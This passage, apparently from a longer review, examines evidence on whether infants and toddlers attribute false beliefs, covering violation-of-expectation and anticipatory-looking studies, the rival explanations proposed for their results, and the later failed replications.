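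In other experiments, infants did show the specific expectation that was missing from the caterpillar study. Hyun-joo Song and Baillargeon showed 14.5-month-old infants an agent who always chose a doll with blue pigtails over a toy skunk. While she was away, someone put each toy in its own lidded box. The doll's box was plain, but the skunk's box had some blue hair sticking out of it. The infants looked longer when she reached for the plain box, as if they expected her to think the doll was in the other one. If she had watched the toys being hidden, they looked longer when she reached for the box with the hair.

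### Two penguins and a key

Scott and Baillargeon tested whether 18-month-olds could also attribute a false belief about which of two objects an agent is looking at. They used a solid toy penguin and a two-piece one that looked identical to it when assembled. In four familiarisation trials, the two-piece penguin started out in pieces. The agent put a key in its bottom half and then put the top on. The penguins swapped sides halfway through, so the infants could not learn that she always reached to the same side.

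In the false-belief test, the agent was absent while a gloved hand assembled the two-piece penguin and put a transparent cover over it. The hand then put an opaque cover over the solid penguin. The agent came back with her key and reached for one of the covers. She expects the two-piece penguin to start in pieces, so she should mistake the whole penguin under the transparent cover for the solid one and conclude that the two-piece penguin, which she wants, is under the opaque cover. An infant who follows this reasoning should be surprised if the agent reaches for the transparent cover.

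The experiment included 28 infants, half of whom saw a true-belief version in which the agent watched everything. In the false-belief condition, infants looked at the transparent-cover reach for 25.5 seconds on average and at the opaque-cover reach for 18.8 seconds. In the true-belief condition, they looked longer at the opaque-cover reach, averaging 21.0 seconds compared with 15.4 for the transparent-cover reach. Twelve of the 14 infants in the false-belief condition and 11 of the 14 in the true-belief condition looked longer at the reach that didn't fit the agent's belief.

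The notes published with *False Belief in Infancy* describe a further experiment, which tested whether infants expect ignorant people to make mistakes. The two covers were now either both transparent or both opaque, so an agent who had been absent could not tell which penguin was which. If infants expected ignorance to lead to error, they should have looked longer when she chose correctly by chance, but they looked equally long at either reach. This is good evidence against the error explanation, at least at 18 months, but no such control exists for the original boxes.

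The penguin results are impressive, but on Scott and Baillargeon's interpretation, infants must work out four things within about half a minute: the agent's goal, what she remembers from earlier trials, what she wrongly concludes about the visible penguin, and what she then wrongly concludes about the hidden one. This is a reason to take simpler explanations seriously.

### Learned associations

Josef Perner, who had helped devise the Maxi story, and Ted Ruffman offered one such explanation in a commentary on the 2005 experiment. They suggested that infants form an association between the actor, the object and the place where they see them together. Infants would then look longer at a test scene that differs from the latest combination, because it takes longer to process. The actor and the toy were last together at the green box in TB-green and FB-green, and at the yellow box in TB-yellow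 and FB-yellow. The association therefore predicts all four results without requiring the infant to consider what the actor sees or believes.

Perner and Ruffman also pointed out that psychologists credit four-year-olds with understanding false belief only because the children show it in a variety of situations. Scott and Baillargeon designed the penguin experiment partly to meet this standard. The agent had always reached for the two-piece penguin, in two different places, so if infants were relying on association, that penguin should have been the familiar choice. Yet infants in the false-belief condition looked longer when she reached for it again. Association could explain this only if the infants had lost track of which penguin was which.

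### Colours, shapes and interrupted memories

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues that infants in these experiments may respond to colours, shapes and movements without taking the actor to be an agent. Her explanation has two parts. The first is perceptual novelty, meaning that infants look longer at a scene the more its visible features differ from what they remember of the earlier trials. The second is retroactive interference, in which a striking event disrupts memory of whatever came just before it. In the false-belief conditions, that event is the actor's reappearance.

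Applied to the two boxes, the explanation works as follows:

1. All the infants had seen three reaches towards the green box, so a reach towards the yellow box was new. This is why infants in TB-green looked longer at it.
2. In TB-yellow, the infants had also just seen the toy move towards the yellow box. That made a reach in the same direction less novel, so they looked longer at the green one.
3. In FB-green, the infants saw the toy move to the yellow box too, but the actor's return disrupted their memory of it. The yellow reach therefore stayed novel.
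4. In FB-yellow, her return disrupted only the memory of the toy's last move, back to the green box. The infants still remembered its earlier move to the yellow box and behaved like those in TB-yellow.

This explanation covers all four conditions but needs an extra assumption. Infants in the two yellow conditions had seen three reaches to the green box and only one movement of the toy to the yellow box, so the green reach should still be more familiar. Heyes replies in her notes that novelty grows with the time since an event, and that the recent movement to the yellow box outweighed the three older reaches. She suggests testing this by varying the number of familiarisation trials and the delays.

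Heyes's appeal to the actor's reappearance is also weaker than it looks. Onishi and Baillargeon report that the actor opened the doors at the start of the test trial in every condition, as she had in all three familiarisation trials. Heyes therefore has to assume that the actor's return was much more disruptive for infants who had not seen her at the end of the previous trial.

Scott and Baillargeon, in *How fresh a look?* (2014), replied that they knew of no evidence that infants find an agent's return after a brief absence so disruptive. They also argued that two decades of work on simpler events show that infants interpret what they see as agents acting on objects. For example, infants in Woodward's two-toy test expect a person to keep choosing the same toy, but not if the other toy was hidden from her when she first chose.

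Scott and Baillargeon's best evidence against Heyes is a version of the penguin experiment without the key. The agent made the same movements with an empty hand, so the infants saw almost the same colours, shapes and movements. The agent also left and came back as before. If novelty and interference had produced the original result, they should have produced it again, but the infants looked about equally long at the two reaches. Scott and Baillargeon argue that without a key to hide, the agent had no reason to prefer either penguin.

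Heyes suggests that waving a shiny key drew the infants' attention to which penguin the agent chose, and that without it they never learned the difference. Scott and Baillargeon find this implausible because one penguin was whole and the other was in pieces, and on Heyes's own theory infants should notice that difference in shape. Scott and Baillargeon's argument is more convincing, although it rests on the no-key group showing no difference, and that group had only 14 infants.

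Heyes regarded the two explanations as tied and proposed an experiment to separate them. Researchers would show infants the same sequence with objects that neither look nor move like agents. If infants still looked longer at the same endings, their looking would not depend on thoughts about minds.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Powell and colleagues, a group at MIT and Harvard, wanted to find out whether infants who do well on one false-belief task also do well on others. They did not set out to challenge the 2005 findings, but they needed a looking-time task that worked, and they used the FB-green condition with infants of 17 to 20 months. An experimenter slid a toy tomato into one of two boxes and closed a curtain, and the tomato then moved by itself to the other box. Unlike in the original study, each infant saw both possible reaches, one after the other.

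The 43 infants looked for an average of 21.0 seconds when the experimenter reached into the box where she had left the tomato and 18.3 seconds when she reached into the box where it really was. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction to the 2005 result. With 43 infants, the team had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

The team then asked Onishi and Baillargeon for advice. The two recommended replacing the curtain with doors, to make it clearer that the experimenter could not see, and having a visible second person move the tomato, so that infants would not think the experimenter knew it could move by itself. Powell and colleagues made both changes, raised the maximum looking time from 30 to 60 seconds and tested 79 more infants. The average looking times were 18.1 and 16.5 seconds. For only the first test trial each infant saw, the comparison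 used in the original design, the averages were 17.6 and 17.4 seconds.

Neither version copied the 2005 experiment exactly, and the team left out the true-belief conditions because it had other aims and too little time. Without them, nobody can tell whether these infants would have expected a well-informed experimenter to reach for the tomato. They may have found the scene confusing. But the infants were older than those in 2005, the second sample was larger than the whole original one, and the original researchers had helped improve the procedure. An effect of 1.4 standard deviations should still have appeared despite the changes.

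Powell and colleagues think that infants of this age notice when someone is unaware of a change but don't work out what she wrongly believes. This would explain both the equal looking and their results from a helping task. In that task, an experimenter tugged at a locked box without knowing that her toy was now in the box next to it. Of 94 infants, 59 opened the box with the toy in it rather than the one she was pulling at. An infant could do this just by realising that she didn't know where her toy was. But the helping task lacked a true-belief condition, so it supports this explanation only weakly.

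Results from Diane Poulin-Dubois's laboratory in Montreal are mixed. In 2012, Yott and Poulin-Dubois gave 18-month-olds the FB-green test after training them to expect that objects are not where they were last seen. The infants still looked longer when the agent reached for the toy's real location, as in the original experiment. But Powell and colleagues list Poulin-Dubois and Yott (2018) among the studies in which infants seemed to register an agent's ignorance without predicting a specific mistake. They also cite it for finding that infants' performance on looking-time tasks did not correlate with their performance on interactive tasks.

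These failures appeared alongside others, including Dörrenberg and colleagues' 2018 test of several nonverbal measures. Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate responded with a commentary, and researchers who had tried to repeat the findings replied in *Do infants understand false beliefs?* (2018). They accepted some of the commentary's arguments but thought it underestimated the problem. They wrote that whether infants have a rich theory of mind is "very much an open question".

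### A toy crane and a second person

Kimberly Burnside and her colleagues in Montreal did obtain the 2005 pattern, but in conditions that make it harder to explain by infants' understanding of belief. In one experiment, they replaced the human actor with a toy crane that had no face or other animal features. Sixteen-month-olds looked longer when the crane went to the box where a person in its place would not have expected the toy to be. Adults who saw the crane did not attribute a belief to it.

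The crane experiment resembles the test Heyes had proposed, and the result is what she would expect. But she had recommended removing cues to agency from the movement as well as the appearance, and the crane still moved as if pursuing a goal. Infants may treat anything that moves this way as an agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether they attribute beliefs too widely or not at all.

Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, then tested whether infants tie a belief to the person who holds it. Two women dressed in different colours first waved to the infant. One of them hid a toy cup, reached for it in two more trials and then watched it move to the yellow box. In the false-belief condition, she closed the doors and the cup moved back to the green box. In the test trial, the other woman, who had been out of sight since the waving,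 sat down behind the boxes and reached into one of them. She had never seen where the cup was, so infants who understood this should not have expected her to reach into either box in particular.

The infants did expect the second woman to reach into one box rather than the other. In the false-belief condition (54 infants), those who saw her reach into the box that fitted the first woman's belief looked for 13.0 seconds on average, while those who saw her reach into the other box looked for 17.9. In the true-belief condition (50 infants), the averages were 9.0 and 13.8 seconds. But when the researchers stopped a film of the false-belief version before the reach and asked 40 preschoolers and 30 adults where the second woman would search, they split almost evenly between the boxes.

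Infants might have assumed that the first woman told the second where the cup was, but only one adult and none of the preschoolers suggested this. The waving might also have led infants to treat what followed as common knowledge, though Burnside and colleagues doubt that this could explain the whole result.

The finding is hard to reconcile with several of the theories. If infants understood belief as adults do, they would not transfer one woman's belief to another. If they tracked only knowledge and ignorance, as Powell and colleagues propose, they should have looked equally long whichever box the ignorant woman chose. A strict association between actor, object and place does not easily explain the finding either, because the infants had never seen the second woman with the cup. Perceptual novelty explains it more easily, since the reaches looked much the same whoever made them. Infants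 may also work out a belief from what one person has seen and then apply it to anyone who appears, which would explain the finding more easily too.

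## Two-year-olds and the reaching agent: Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)

Onishi and Baillargeon used only two boxes, one of which held the toy, so they couldn't tell whether infants expected the actor to make a specific mistake or just to choose wrongly. In *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) tried to settle this by removing the object altogether and recording where toddlers looked before the actor reached. They also avoided speech, suspecting that the younger children in Clements and Perner's test thought the experimenter's "where" referred to the hidden object and so looked at its real location.

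### The video

A woman sits behind a panel with two windows. An opaque box with a lid sits in front of each window. She turns her head to follow what happens but wears a visor, so the child can't use her eyes as a clue. In the first familiarisation trial, a bear puppet puts a ball in the left box and leaves. Both windows light up and a chime sounds. The woman then reaches through the left window, opens the box and takes out the ball, smiling. In the second familiarisation trial, the puppet puts the ball in the right box, and the video ends when her hand touches the lid. These trials show the child that the woman wants the ball and that the light and chime mean she is about to reach.

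Each child then saw one of two test trials, which the researchers called false belief 1 (FB1) and false belief 2 (FB2).

- **FB1:** The puppet puts the ball in the left box, then moves it to the right box while the woman watches. It goes back to close the left box and leaves. A phone rings and she turns away. The puppet returns, takes the ball out of the right box and carries it off. She should now believe that the ball is in the right box.
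- **FB2:** The puppet puts the ball in the left box and leaves. The phone rings and the woman turns away. The puppet moves the ball to the right box, then takes it out and carries it off. She should now believe that the ball is still in the left box.

The phone stops ringing, the woman turns back, and the windows light up as the chime sounds. She keeps her head centred and never reaches. Ten adults who watched only this last part couldn't tell which window she would open.

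### Two conditions and a missing ball

Removing the ball prevents children from looking at a box simply because they know the ball is there. It also helps to distinguish false belief from ignorance. Both boxes are empty, so either choice is wrong, and a child who expects an ignorant woman to make some mistake has no reason to look at one window more than the other.

The test has no true-belief control, which is a drawback. If the woman had watched the puppet carry the ball away, she would have had no reason to reach into either box, so the child would have had no correct place to look. Southgate and colleagues instead compared FB1 with FB2, because most simple strategies lead to the correct window in only one of the two conditions.

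| What might guide the child's look | Window in FB1 | Window in FB2 |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's belief | Right | Left |
| The first place the ball was | Left | Left |
| The last place the ball was | Right | Right |
| The last place the woman attended to | Left | Left |
| The window she last reached through | Right | Right |
| The place where she last saw the ball | Right | Left |

A child who just looks at the ball's last hiding place will pass FB1 and fail FB2. Success in FB1 is therefore weak evidence unless children of the same age also succeed in FB2.

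The behaviour rule in the last row of the table, that people search where they last saw something, predicts the same looks as an understanding of belief. Southgate and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it unlikely that two-year-olds rely on such rules, because it would take a great many of them to explain everything that children this age seem to understand about other people. Some of the same researchers later used blindfolds to address the problem.

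### Seventeen of twenty

The researchers tested 36 children and kept 20, ten in each condition, with an average age of 25 months. They excluded 11 for failing to look at the correct window before the reach in the second familiarisation trial, and five for other reasons, such as looking away at the crucial moment.

When the windows lit up in the test trial, 17 of the 20 children looked first at the window that matched the woman's false belief (nine of ten in FB1 and eight of ten in FB2). Random choices would produce a result this lopsided about three times in a thousand. The children also looked longer at the correct window, for an average of 956 milliseconds compared with 496 for the other. These averages give a differential looking score (DLS) of about 0.32.

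Southgate and colleagues concluded that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs, and that younger children fail the spoken test because of its other demands. Many researchers reused the design with other groups, including adults and autistic children, and it later became the model for a test of great apes. But FB2, the condition that rules out the explanation that children simply looked at the ball's last hiding place, included only ten children, and eight correct out of ten is not significantly better than chance on its own.

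### Three failures in 2018

Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, filmed new videos closely modelled on the originals. They used only FB2, because it is harder to pass with a simple strategy. Their first experiment tested 48 children, mostly aged two or three, and kept 20 after exclusions. Seven of the 20 looked first at the correct window.

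The team then preregistered a second experiment, recording their plan before collecting data, and tested 78 children aged 25 months. Only 17 met the criteria, and six of them looked first at the correct window. On average, the 17 children looked at the wrong window for 721 milliseconds and at the correct one for 255. Adults did better with the same video, as 36 of the 54 who met the criteria looked first at the correct window.

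The light and chime lasted a second longer in the new video than in the original, so children learned to expect the reach 3.75 seconds after the signal began instead of 2.75. The researchers still scored only the first 1.75 seconds, so they may have missed some later looks.

Grosse Wiesmann, Friederici and colleagues (2018) avoided differences of this kind by using the original videos in a longitudinal study. They tested 46 two-year-olds, many of whom returned at three and four, and showed each child both FB1 and FB2. The average DLS was at chance at two (−0.03) and three (−0.05), then rose to 0.30 at four, around the age when children begin to pass the spoken test.

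A file conversion had made the phone too quiet in these recordings. This could have mattered because Heyes had suggested that the loud ringing in the original distracted children from the ball. Children who missed the ball's later moves might have looked at the correct window because they remembered the ball being there, not because of the woman's belief. Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues therefore tested another 50 toddlers aged 25 months, about half with a clearly audible phone and half with no sound. Of the 50, 25 looked first at the correct window, and the sound made no difference.

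In *How robust are anticipatory looking measures of Theory of Mind?*, Kulke, Reiß and colleagues tested by far the largest group, 460 children aged two to six. They filmed new videos from the original scripts and showed four familiarisation trials instead of two. Of the 20 children aged 24 or 25 months who looked at a window in time, eight looked first at the correct one. In the whole sample, 54% of the children who looked in time looked first at the correct window, which is not significantly above chance.

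Adding spoken narration does not seem to solve the replication problem. FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, an entry in a public replication database, lists a further study from 2018 in which Kulke and Rakoczy examined the role of narration and still could not reproduce the original looking patterns.

### Success in FB1 and failure in FB2

The results look less random when FB1 and FB2 are separated. In the table below, a positive score means that participants looked longer at the window that matched the woman's belief. The table includes *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021), which used a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling its scores and subtracting 1 converts them to the DLS.

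| Participants | Average DLS in FB1 | Average DLS in FB2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 toddlers aged 25 months (Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues) | 0.25 | −0.28 |
| 48 toddlers aged 24 to 26 months (Kampis and colleagues) | 0.08 | −0.34 |
| 452 children aged two to six (Kulke and colleagues) | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| 40 children aged four and a half to five and a half (Kulke and colleagues) | 0.53 | −0.60 |
| Younger adults (Kulke and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.23 |

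A child who looked at the ball's last hiding place would score positive in FB1 and negative in FB2. The children aged about five had similar scores. They looked mainly at the wrong window in FB2, even though most children that age can say where Sally will look for her marble.

In the original videos, the correct window is always on the right in FB1 and on the left in FB2, so a general preference for the right would also produce success in FB1 and failure in FB2. Kampis and colleagues' toddlers did tend to look longer to the right. But Schuwerk and colleagues showed half their children a mirror image of the video and still found no success in FB2, so a preference for one side can't explain all the failures.

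Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues suggest that FB2 is harder because the child has to remember the woman's outdated belief while the ball moves twice, whereas in FB1 it moves only once after she turns away. They doubt that the four-year-olds in their study were just following the ball, since this would have put their FB2 scores below chance, not at chance. However, the slightly older children in the table did score well below chance. Even if the memory explanation is right, the original argument is still poorly supported. If FB2 is too difficult to reveal what children understand, only FB1 is left as evidence, and children can pass it just by looking at the last hiding place.

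Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues list three successful replications with children aged two or three, but most of these used only FB1. The exception was a 2016 study by Wang and Leslie, in which young children passed a version of FB2.

### The original authors try again

In 2021, Victoria Southgate and Gergely Csibra, two of the original authors, published a new replication attempt with Kampis and colleagues. They tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months, half in Copenhagen and half in Budapest. They used the original videos but replaced the phone with a bell, because children in 2019 might not recognise an old ringtone. They preregistered the study and planned a sample large enough to leave 40 children even if they excluded three-quarters.

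They also corrected an error in the 2007 paper, which gave the time from the start of the signal to the opening of the window as 1.75 seconds instead of 2.75. They scored looks over the full 2.75 seconds and got much the same results with the shorter period.

After excluding 70 children, mostly for inattention, the team had 90 who provided usable looks in the second familiarisation trial. In this trial, the woman has just watched the puppet put the ball in the right-hand box, and it is still there. A child can predict her reach from her goal and the ball's location, without considering whether her belief differs from reality. Yet only 49 of the 90 children (54%) looked first to the side where she was about to reach, which is little better than chance.

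Of the 49 children who looked to the correct side in familiarisation, 22 also did so in the test trial (15 of 31 in FB1 and 7 of 18 in FB2).

This result undermines the test because if children don't look ahead to the woman's reach when it is easy to predict, researchers can't treat their looks in the harder trial as evidence about belief. Kampis and colleagues concluded that researchers should no longer cite the 2007 result as evidence that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs.

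For the same reason, the new result is not evidence that two-year-olds lack the ability. A toddler might understand what the woman believes but look back and forth between the lit windows, or might not care what she does next. Even adults can fail this kind of test. In one version of Wang and Leslie's 2016 study, the ball stayed in the second box, and neither children nor adults looked at the correct window, although adults can surely work out where the woman will reach. Kampis and colleagues infer that people's eye movements don't always reveal their predictions. They also wonder whether a video that held toddlers' attention in 2006 was still interesting enough 14 years later. The ManyBabies 2 project made new videos partly for this reason.

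The familiarisation results from 2007 also look weaker in retrospect. Twenty children passed the familiarisation criterion and 11 failed. If the children had been looking at random, 20 or more would have passed about 7% of the time, so it is not clear that the original group was predicting the woman's actions either.

### Excluding children who fail familiarisation

Southgate and colleagues had good reason to exclude children who failed familiarisation, since a child who doesn't anticipate a simple reach is unlikely to anticipate one based on a false belief. The second familiarisation trial serves much the same purpose as the control questions in the spoken test.

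But with only one trial and two windows, half of the children who look at random will pass. In the 2021 data, 41 of the 90 children looked to the wrong side. If they were choosing at random, about as many others must have looked to the correct side by luck, so only about eight of the 49 who looked there were anticipating the reach. The same calculation for 2007 gives about nine of the 20.

If passing the criterion reliably showed that a child was predicting the woman's actions, children who passed should have done better in the test trial than those who failed. Kulke and colleagues found no such difference, although nearly half of their 460 children would have failed. Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues also found no difference. When Schuwerk and colleagues put the excluded 25-month-olds back into the analysis, 28 of 58 looked first at the correct window.

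Excluding so many children can also distort the sample because, as Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues point out, those who pass may be more mature than average. Schuwerk and colleagues lost 65% of their 25-month-olds this way and stopped early, because they would have had to test about 230 children to keep 50.

The original videos have a subtler problem. The ball is always in the right-hand box in the second familiarisation trial, so the researchers keep only children who have just looked to the right. Kampis and colleagues found that children tended to look to the same side again in the test trial. A child who does this will pass FB1 and fail FB2, whatever the woman believes.

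The rule also makes a null result hard to interpret. Researchers who apply it may be left with a small group made up mostly of lucky guessers, but without it they include children who have shown no sign of predicting anything. Giving each child many trials is a better solution because one lucky look then matters much less.

### A mouse in a tunnel

*Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction* (Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues, 2022) took this approach with a different film, which Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues had created for a 2017 experiment. A mouse runs through a Y-shaped tunnel and hides in one of two boxes at the ends, while a second animal watches and then follows it. In the false-belief trials, the mouse moves to the other box and then leaves the scene. The second animal never sees the mouse leave. It sees the move between boxes in FB1 but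 misses it in FB2.

In 2017, three- and four-year-olds looked to the correct side 54% of the time across FB1 and FB2 combined, slightly but significantly above chance. Kaltefleiter and colleagues followed 185 children from 27 to 52 months of age, although many missed a session and only 71 took part at the oldest age. Each session included ten familiarisation trials and six trials each of FB1 and FB2. The team left out trials in which a child missed something important, but excluded no children for failing familiarisation. The percentages below combine first looks with longer looks.

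| Age | Familiarisation | FB1 | FB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months | 71% | 60% | 42% |
| 36 months | 69% | 57% | 43% |
| 52 months | 70% | 55% | 45% |

FB1 and FB2 together averaged almost exactly 50% at every age, so the 2017 result did not replicate. The children's failure is more informative than the one in 2021 because, during familiarisation, they were clearly predicting where the animal would go. They weren't just guessing, since their FB2 scores were significantly below chance. They looked longer at the mouse's last hiding place whether or not the other animal had seen it go there.

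In *Invited Commentary* (2018), Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate defended the early findings, citing more than 30 published reports of false-belief understanding in children aged 6 to 36 months, from 11 different methods. According to Kaltefleiter and colleagues, they also argued that children in the failed replications could not simply have been looking at the last hiding place. Children doing that would have done well in familiarisation, where the object is still in its box, and badly in FB2, but the children in the replications had often performed at chance in both. With the mouse film, however, children did well in familiarisation and scored below chance in FB2, as expected if they were following the mouse.

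Kaltefleiter and colleagues found one sign that FB1 measures more than this. At 52 months, children who did better on spoken false-belief questions tended to do better in FB1 (a modest correlation of 0.29). There was no such relationship for FB2 or familiarisation. FB2 may demand too much memory, as Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues proposed, but then we might expect scores to improve between ages two and four, and they did not improve significantly. The 52-month-olds averaged 1.35 out of 2 on the spoken questions, so many of them could say what a mistaken person would do. They still scored below chance in FB2, so the same result at 27 months can't show that younger children have no understanding of false belief.

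## Seven-month-olds and the ball behind the screen: Kovács, Téglás and Endress (2010)

In most false-belief experiments, the subject watches an agent reach for an object or waits for her to. In *The Social Sense*, Kovács, Téglás and Endress (2010) designed a task in which the agent doesn't have to do anything. Subjects watched for a ball behind a screen while a cartoon character saw some of the same events. The team concluded that adults and seven-month-olds keep track of what the character believes, and that his belief affects what they expect to see.

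### Four films

In each film, the agent puts a ball on a table. The ball rolls behind a screen and, while the agent is still watching, either stays there or rolls out of the scene. The agent then leaves. While he is away, the ball may move again, and only the subject sees this. The agent then comes back and the screen drops.

In the first experiment, 24 adults watched 40 of these films and pressed a button as soon as they saw the ball. The ball was there half the time, whatever the film had led them to expect. The last column of the table shows how much faster, in standard deviations, they responded than when neither they nor the agent expected the ball.

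| Who expects the ball | Ball's move while the agent watches | Ball's move while he is away | Adults' gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and agent | Stays behind the screen | None | 0.71 |
| Subject only | Leaves | Comes back | 0.70 |
| Agent only | Stays behind the screen | Leaves | 0.49 |
| Neither | Leaves | None | Baseline |

Unsurprisingly, adults were faster when they expected the ball. But they were also faster when only the agent expected it, even though the adults themselves had seen it leave. The effect persisted in a second experiment, in which a pile of boxes came in at the end instead of the agent. It disappeared in a third, in which the ball moved in the same ways but no agent appeared at any point in the film.

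Kovács and colleagues tested four groups of 14 infants using the violation-of-expectation method. The screen now dropped to reveal an empty table, and the researchers measured how long the infants looked at it. Every infant saw one film in which neither the infant nor the agent should have expected a ball, and another film for comparison.

Infants looked longer at the empty table when both they and the agent should have expected a ball. They also looked longer when only the agent should have expected one, whether the agent or a pile of boxes came in at the end. The published statistics correspond to effects of 0.64, 0.72 and 0.69 standard deviations. The remaining group saw the agent-only and baseline films without the screen dropping and looked equally long at both, so the infants didn't simply find one film more interesting.

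### A bystander's belief

Unlike Sally's belief in the marble story, the agent's belief in the ball task doesn't help the subject, and nobody asks the subject about it. In the most important films, the belief is also false. Someone who knows that the ball has gone should treat the belief as a fact about the agent, not as evidence of what is behind the screen.

Kovács and colleagues inferred that people work out an agent's beliefs automatically, just because the agent is present, and store those beliefs in much the same form as their own. They suggested that this "social sense" may be specific to humans. Other researchers later gave a version of the task to rhesus macaques. If the interpretation is right, infants track beliefs at seven months, about half the age of the infants in Onishi and Baillargeon's study.

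### The second button

Two groups, at MIT and Stanford, independently tried to repeat the adult experiment and then collaborated. *A second look at automatic theory of mind* (Phillips, Ong and colleagues, 2015) reported three direct replications with 150 adults after exclusions. All three succeeded, with adults responding faster when only the agent expected the ball than when nobody did, by 0.59, 0.47 and 0.42 standard deviations. FORRT lists another successful replication from 2018.

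However, the theory could not explain one pattern in the new data. Adults tended to be slower when both they and the agent expected the ball than when only they did, although the agent's belief should have helped them. The results also stayed the same in two versions of the task that should have changed them. In one, participants had to respond when the ball was absent, but an agent who expected the ball still sped them up. In the other, a wall blocked the agent's view of the ball throughout.

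Phillips and colleagues traced the problem to a detail in the supplement to the 2010 paper. To show that they were paying attention, participants had to press a separate button when the agent left. Because he left at different times in different films, the gap between this press and the ball response varied. People respond more slowly if they have just responded to something else. When neither the participant nor the agent expected the ball, the agent left late, so participants had little time between the two presses. This slowed their responses in the baseline condition and made those in the agent-only condition look fast by comparison. The agent also left late when both expected the ball, which explains why participants were slow in that condition.

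The team then separated the button press from the agent's belief. When they replaced the agent with a light bulb that came on at the times he would have left, the same pattern appeared. In two further studies, with 241 adults, the agent was present but participants responded to the bulb, which came on at times unrelated to anyone's belief. The pattern disappeared. For each second the bulb was delayed, participants responded to the ball about 10 to 12 milliseconds more slowly.

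Other researchers who use the task doubt that timing explains everything. Annabel Nijhof and colleagues argued in *Measuring Mentalizing Ability* (2016) that it did not fully explain their own results with shortened versions of the films. El Kaddouri, Bardi and colleagues tested the explanation directly in *Measuring spontaneous mentalizing with a ball detection task*. They matched the timings across conditions and still found the effect, according to Kampis and Kovács (2022) in *Seeing the World From Others’ Perspective*. This conflicts with the light-bulb studies, so it remains unclear whether adults track beliefs automatically. The original adult experiment can't resolve this because its timings were not matched.

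The infants pressed no buttons, so this explanation can't account for their looking times. Phillips and colleagues say their studies don't undermine the infant evidence, but they point out that the films also differ in the timing and order of events. In the agent-only film, the ball leaves after the agent has gone, whereas in the baseline film it leaves while he is still there. Heyes's idea of retroactive interference could therefore apply. If the arrival of the agent or the boxes made infants forget that the ball had just left, they would be surprised to find the table empty.

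The control in which the screen never dropped does not rule out a memory error, because infants who had forgotten the ball's exit would have seen nothing surprising. The lack of a difference is also weak evidence, since the group had only 14 infants. The 2010 results are consistent with both a memory error and infants tracking the agent's belief.

### Southgate's altercentric proposal

Victoria Southgate, who led the 2007 study of two-year-olds, has since proposed that infants do make a memory error, caused by other people's attention. She begins *Are infants altercentric?* (2020) by pointing out that three-year-olds fail the Sally test and that even adults find it hard to set aside their own point of view. Infants have much poorer inhibition, yet in many experiments their own knowledge doesn't seem to interfere with their performance.

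Southgate proposes that infants remember an event better when someone else is attending to it, and that they do not yet have a sense of self that would give weight to their own view. They therefore don't have two competing views to manage. On this account, if an infant and an agent see a ball go behind one screen, and the infant alone then sees it move behind another, the infant will remember it behind the first. Southgate calls this an altercentric bias, in contrast to the egocentrism that Piaget attributed to young children. She expects the bias to fade in the second year, as children become aware of themselves.

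An infant with this altercentric bias represents the ball in a single, incorrect location, and expects the agent to search there because she thinks the ball is there. She is not attributing a false belief, which would require her to represent both where the ball is and where the agent thinks it is. Three-year-olds who fail the spoken test also expect the agent to search where they think the marble is, but they remember its location correctly.

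Researchers could test the difference with something like the Sally test's control question about where the marble really is. A child who understands Sally's mistake gets this right, but an infant with an altercentric bias would get it wrong.

### Searching an empty box

Kampis and Kovács tested whether another person's belief affects how long 14-month-olds search for a toy. A woman put one or two toys in a box that the infants could reach into but not see into. A second experimenter then removed, added or swapped a toy, either in front of the woman or after she had left the room. The woman came back and took out one toy, and the infant had 15 seconds to search. Each infant had two trials, one in which the woman should have thought that a toy was left in the box and one in which she should have thought it was empty. The infant knew the same thing about the box in both trials.

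The 96 infants searched for an average of 0.9 seconds longer when the woman should have thought a toy was left. The effect was small (0.26 standard deviations) and appeared only in infants who had that trial first. The difference remained when the researchers compared different infants on their first trials alone, with averages of 6.5 and 5.0 seconds.

In another experiment, the second experimenter turned a toy inside out so that it looked like a different one. If the woman missed this and then took out the "new" toy, she should have thought the old one was still in the box. Thirty-two infants who showed in separate trials that they could follow the trick searched 1.3 seconds longer when the woman had missed it than when she had seen it. Another 32, who did not follow the trick, showed no reliable difference.

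Kampis and Kovács argue that infants can represent how an object looks to someone else, an ability that psychologists often think develops late. They accept that their results could reflect either belief attribution or an altercentric bias, but they do not discuss a problem with the bias explanation. The second experimenter made every change, so the infants never saw one alone. If infants remember best what others attend to, they should have remembered these changes well, unless the attention of the woman who had played with them mattered more.

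### Where infants remember the ball

Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023), in *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, tested the memory error directly. In their animations, a conveyor belt carried a ball behind one screen and then another. One of the screens then dropped, always revealing an empty space. With no agent in the scene, eight-month-olds looked slightly longer when the ball was missing from its last hiding place, so they seemed to remember where it was.

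In the main condition, an agent watched the ball go behind the first screen. Curtains then closed in front of her, and the ball moved behind the second screen. Sixty-four infants, half of them in a repeat of the experiment, now looked longer if the ball was missing from behind the first screen, even though it had moved to the second. They had watched the ball for about 82% of its second move, the same as infants who never saw an agent, so they had not been too distracted to follow it. The agent did not return before the screen dropped, so her return can't have disrupted their memory.

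Another result did not fit the proposal. When the agent watched both moves, the infants should have remembered the ball's last location especially well, but they looked equally long at either location when it was empty. Two further conditions in which she saw the ball go to its last location produced the same result. Manea and colleagues later found, in an unplanned analysis, that infants who divided their attention between the agent and the ball did seem to remember the last location. At 12 months, the memory error had gone, and infants in the main condition showed no expectation about either location.

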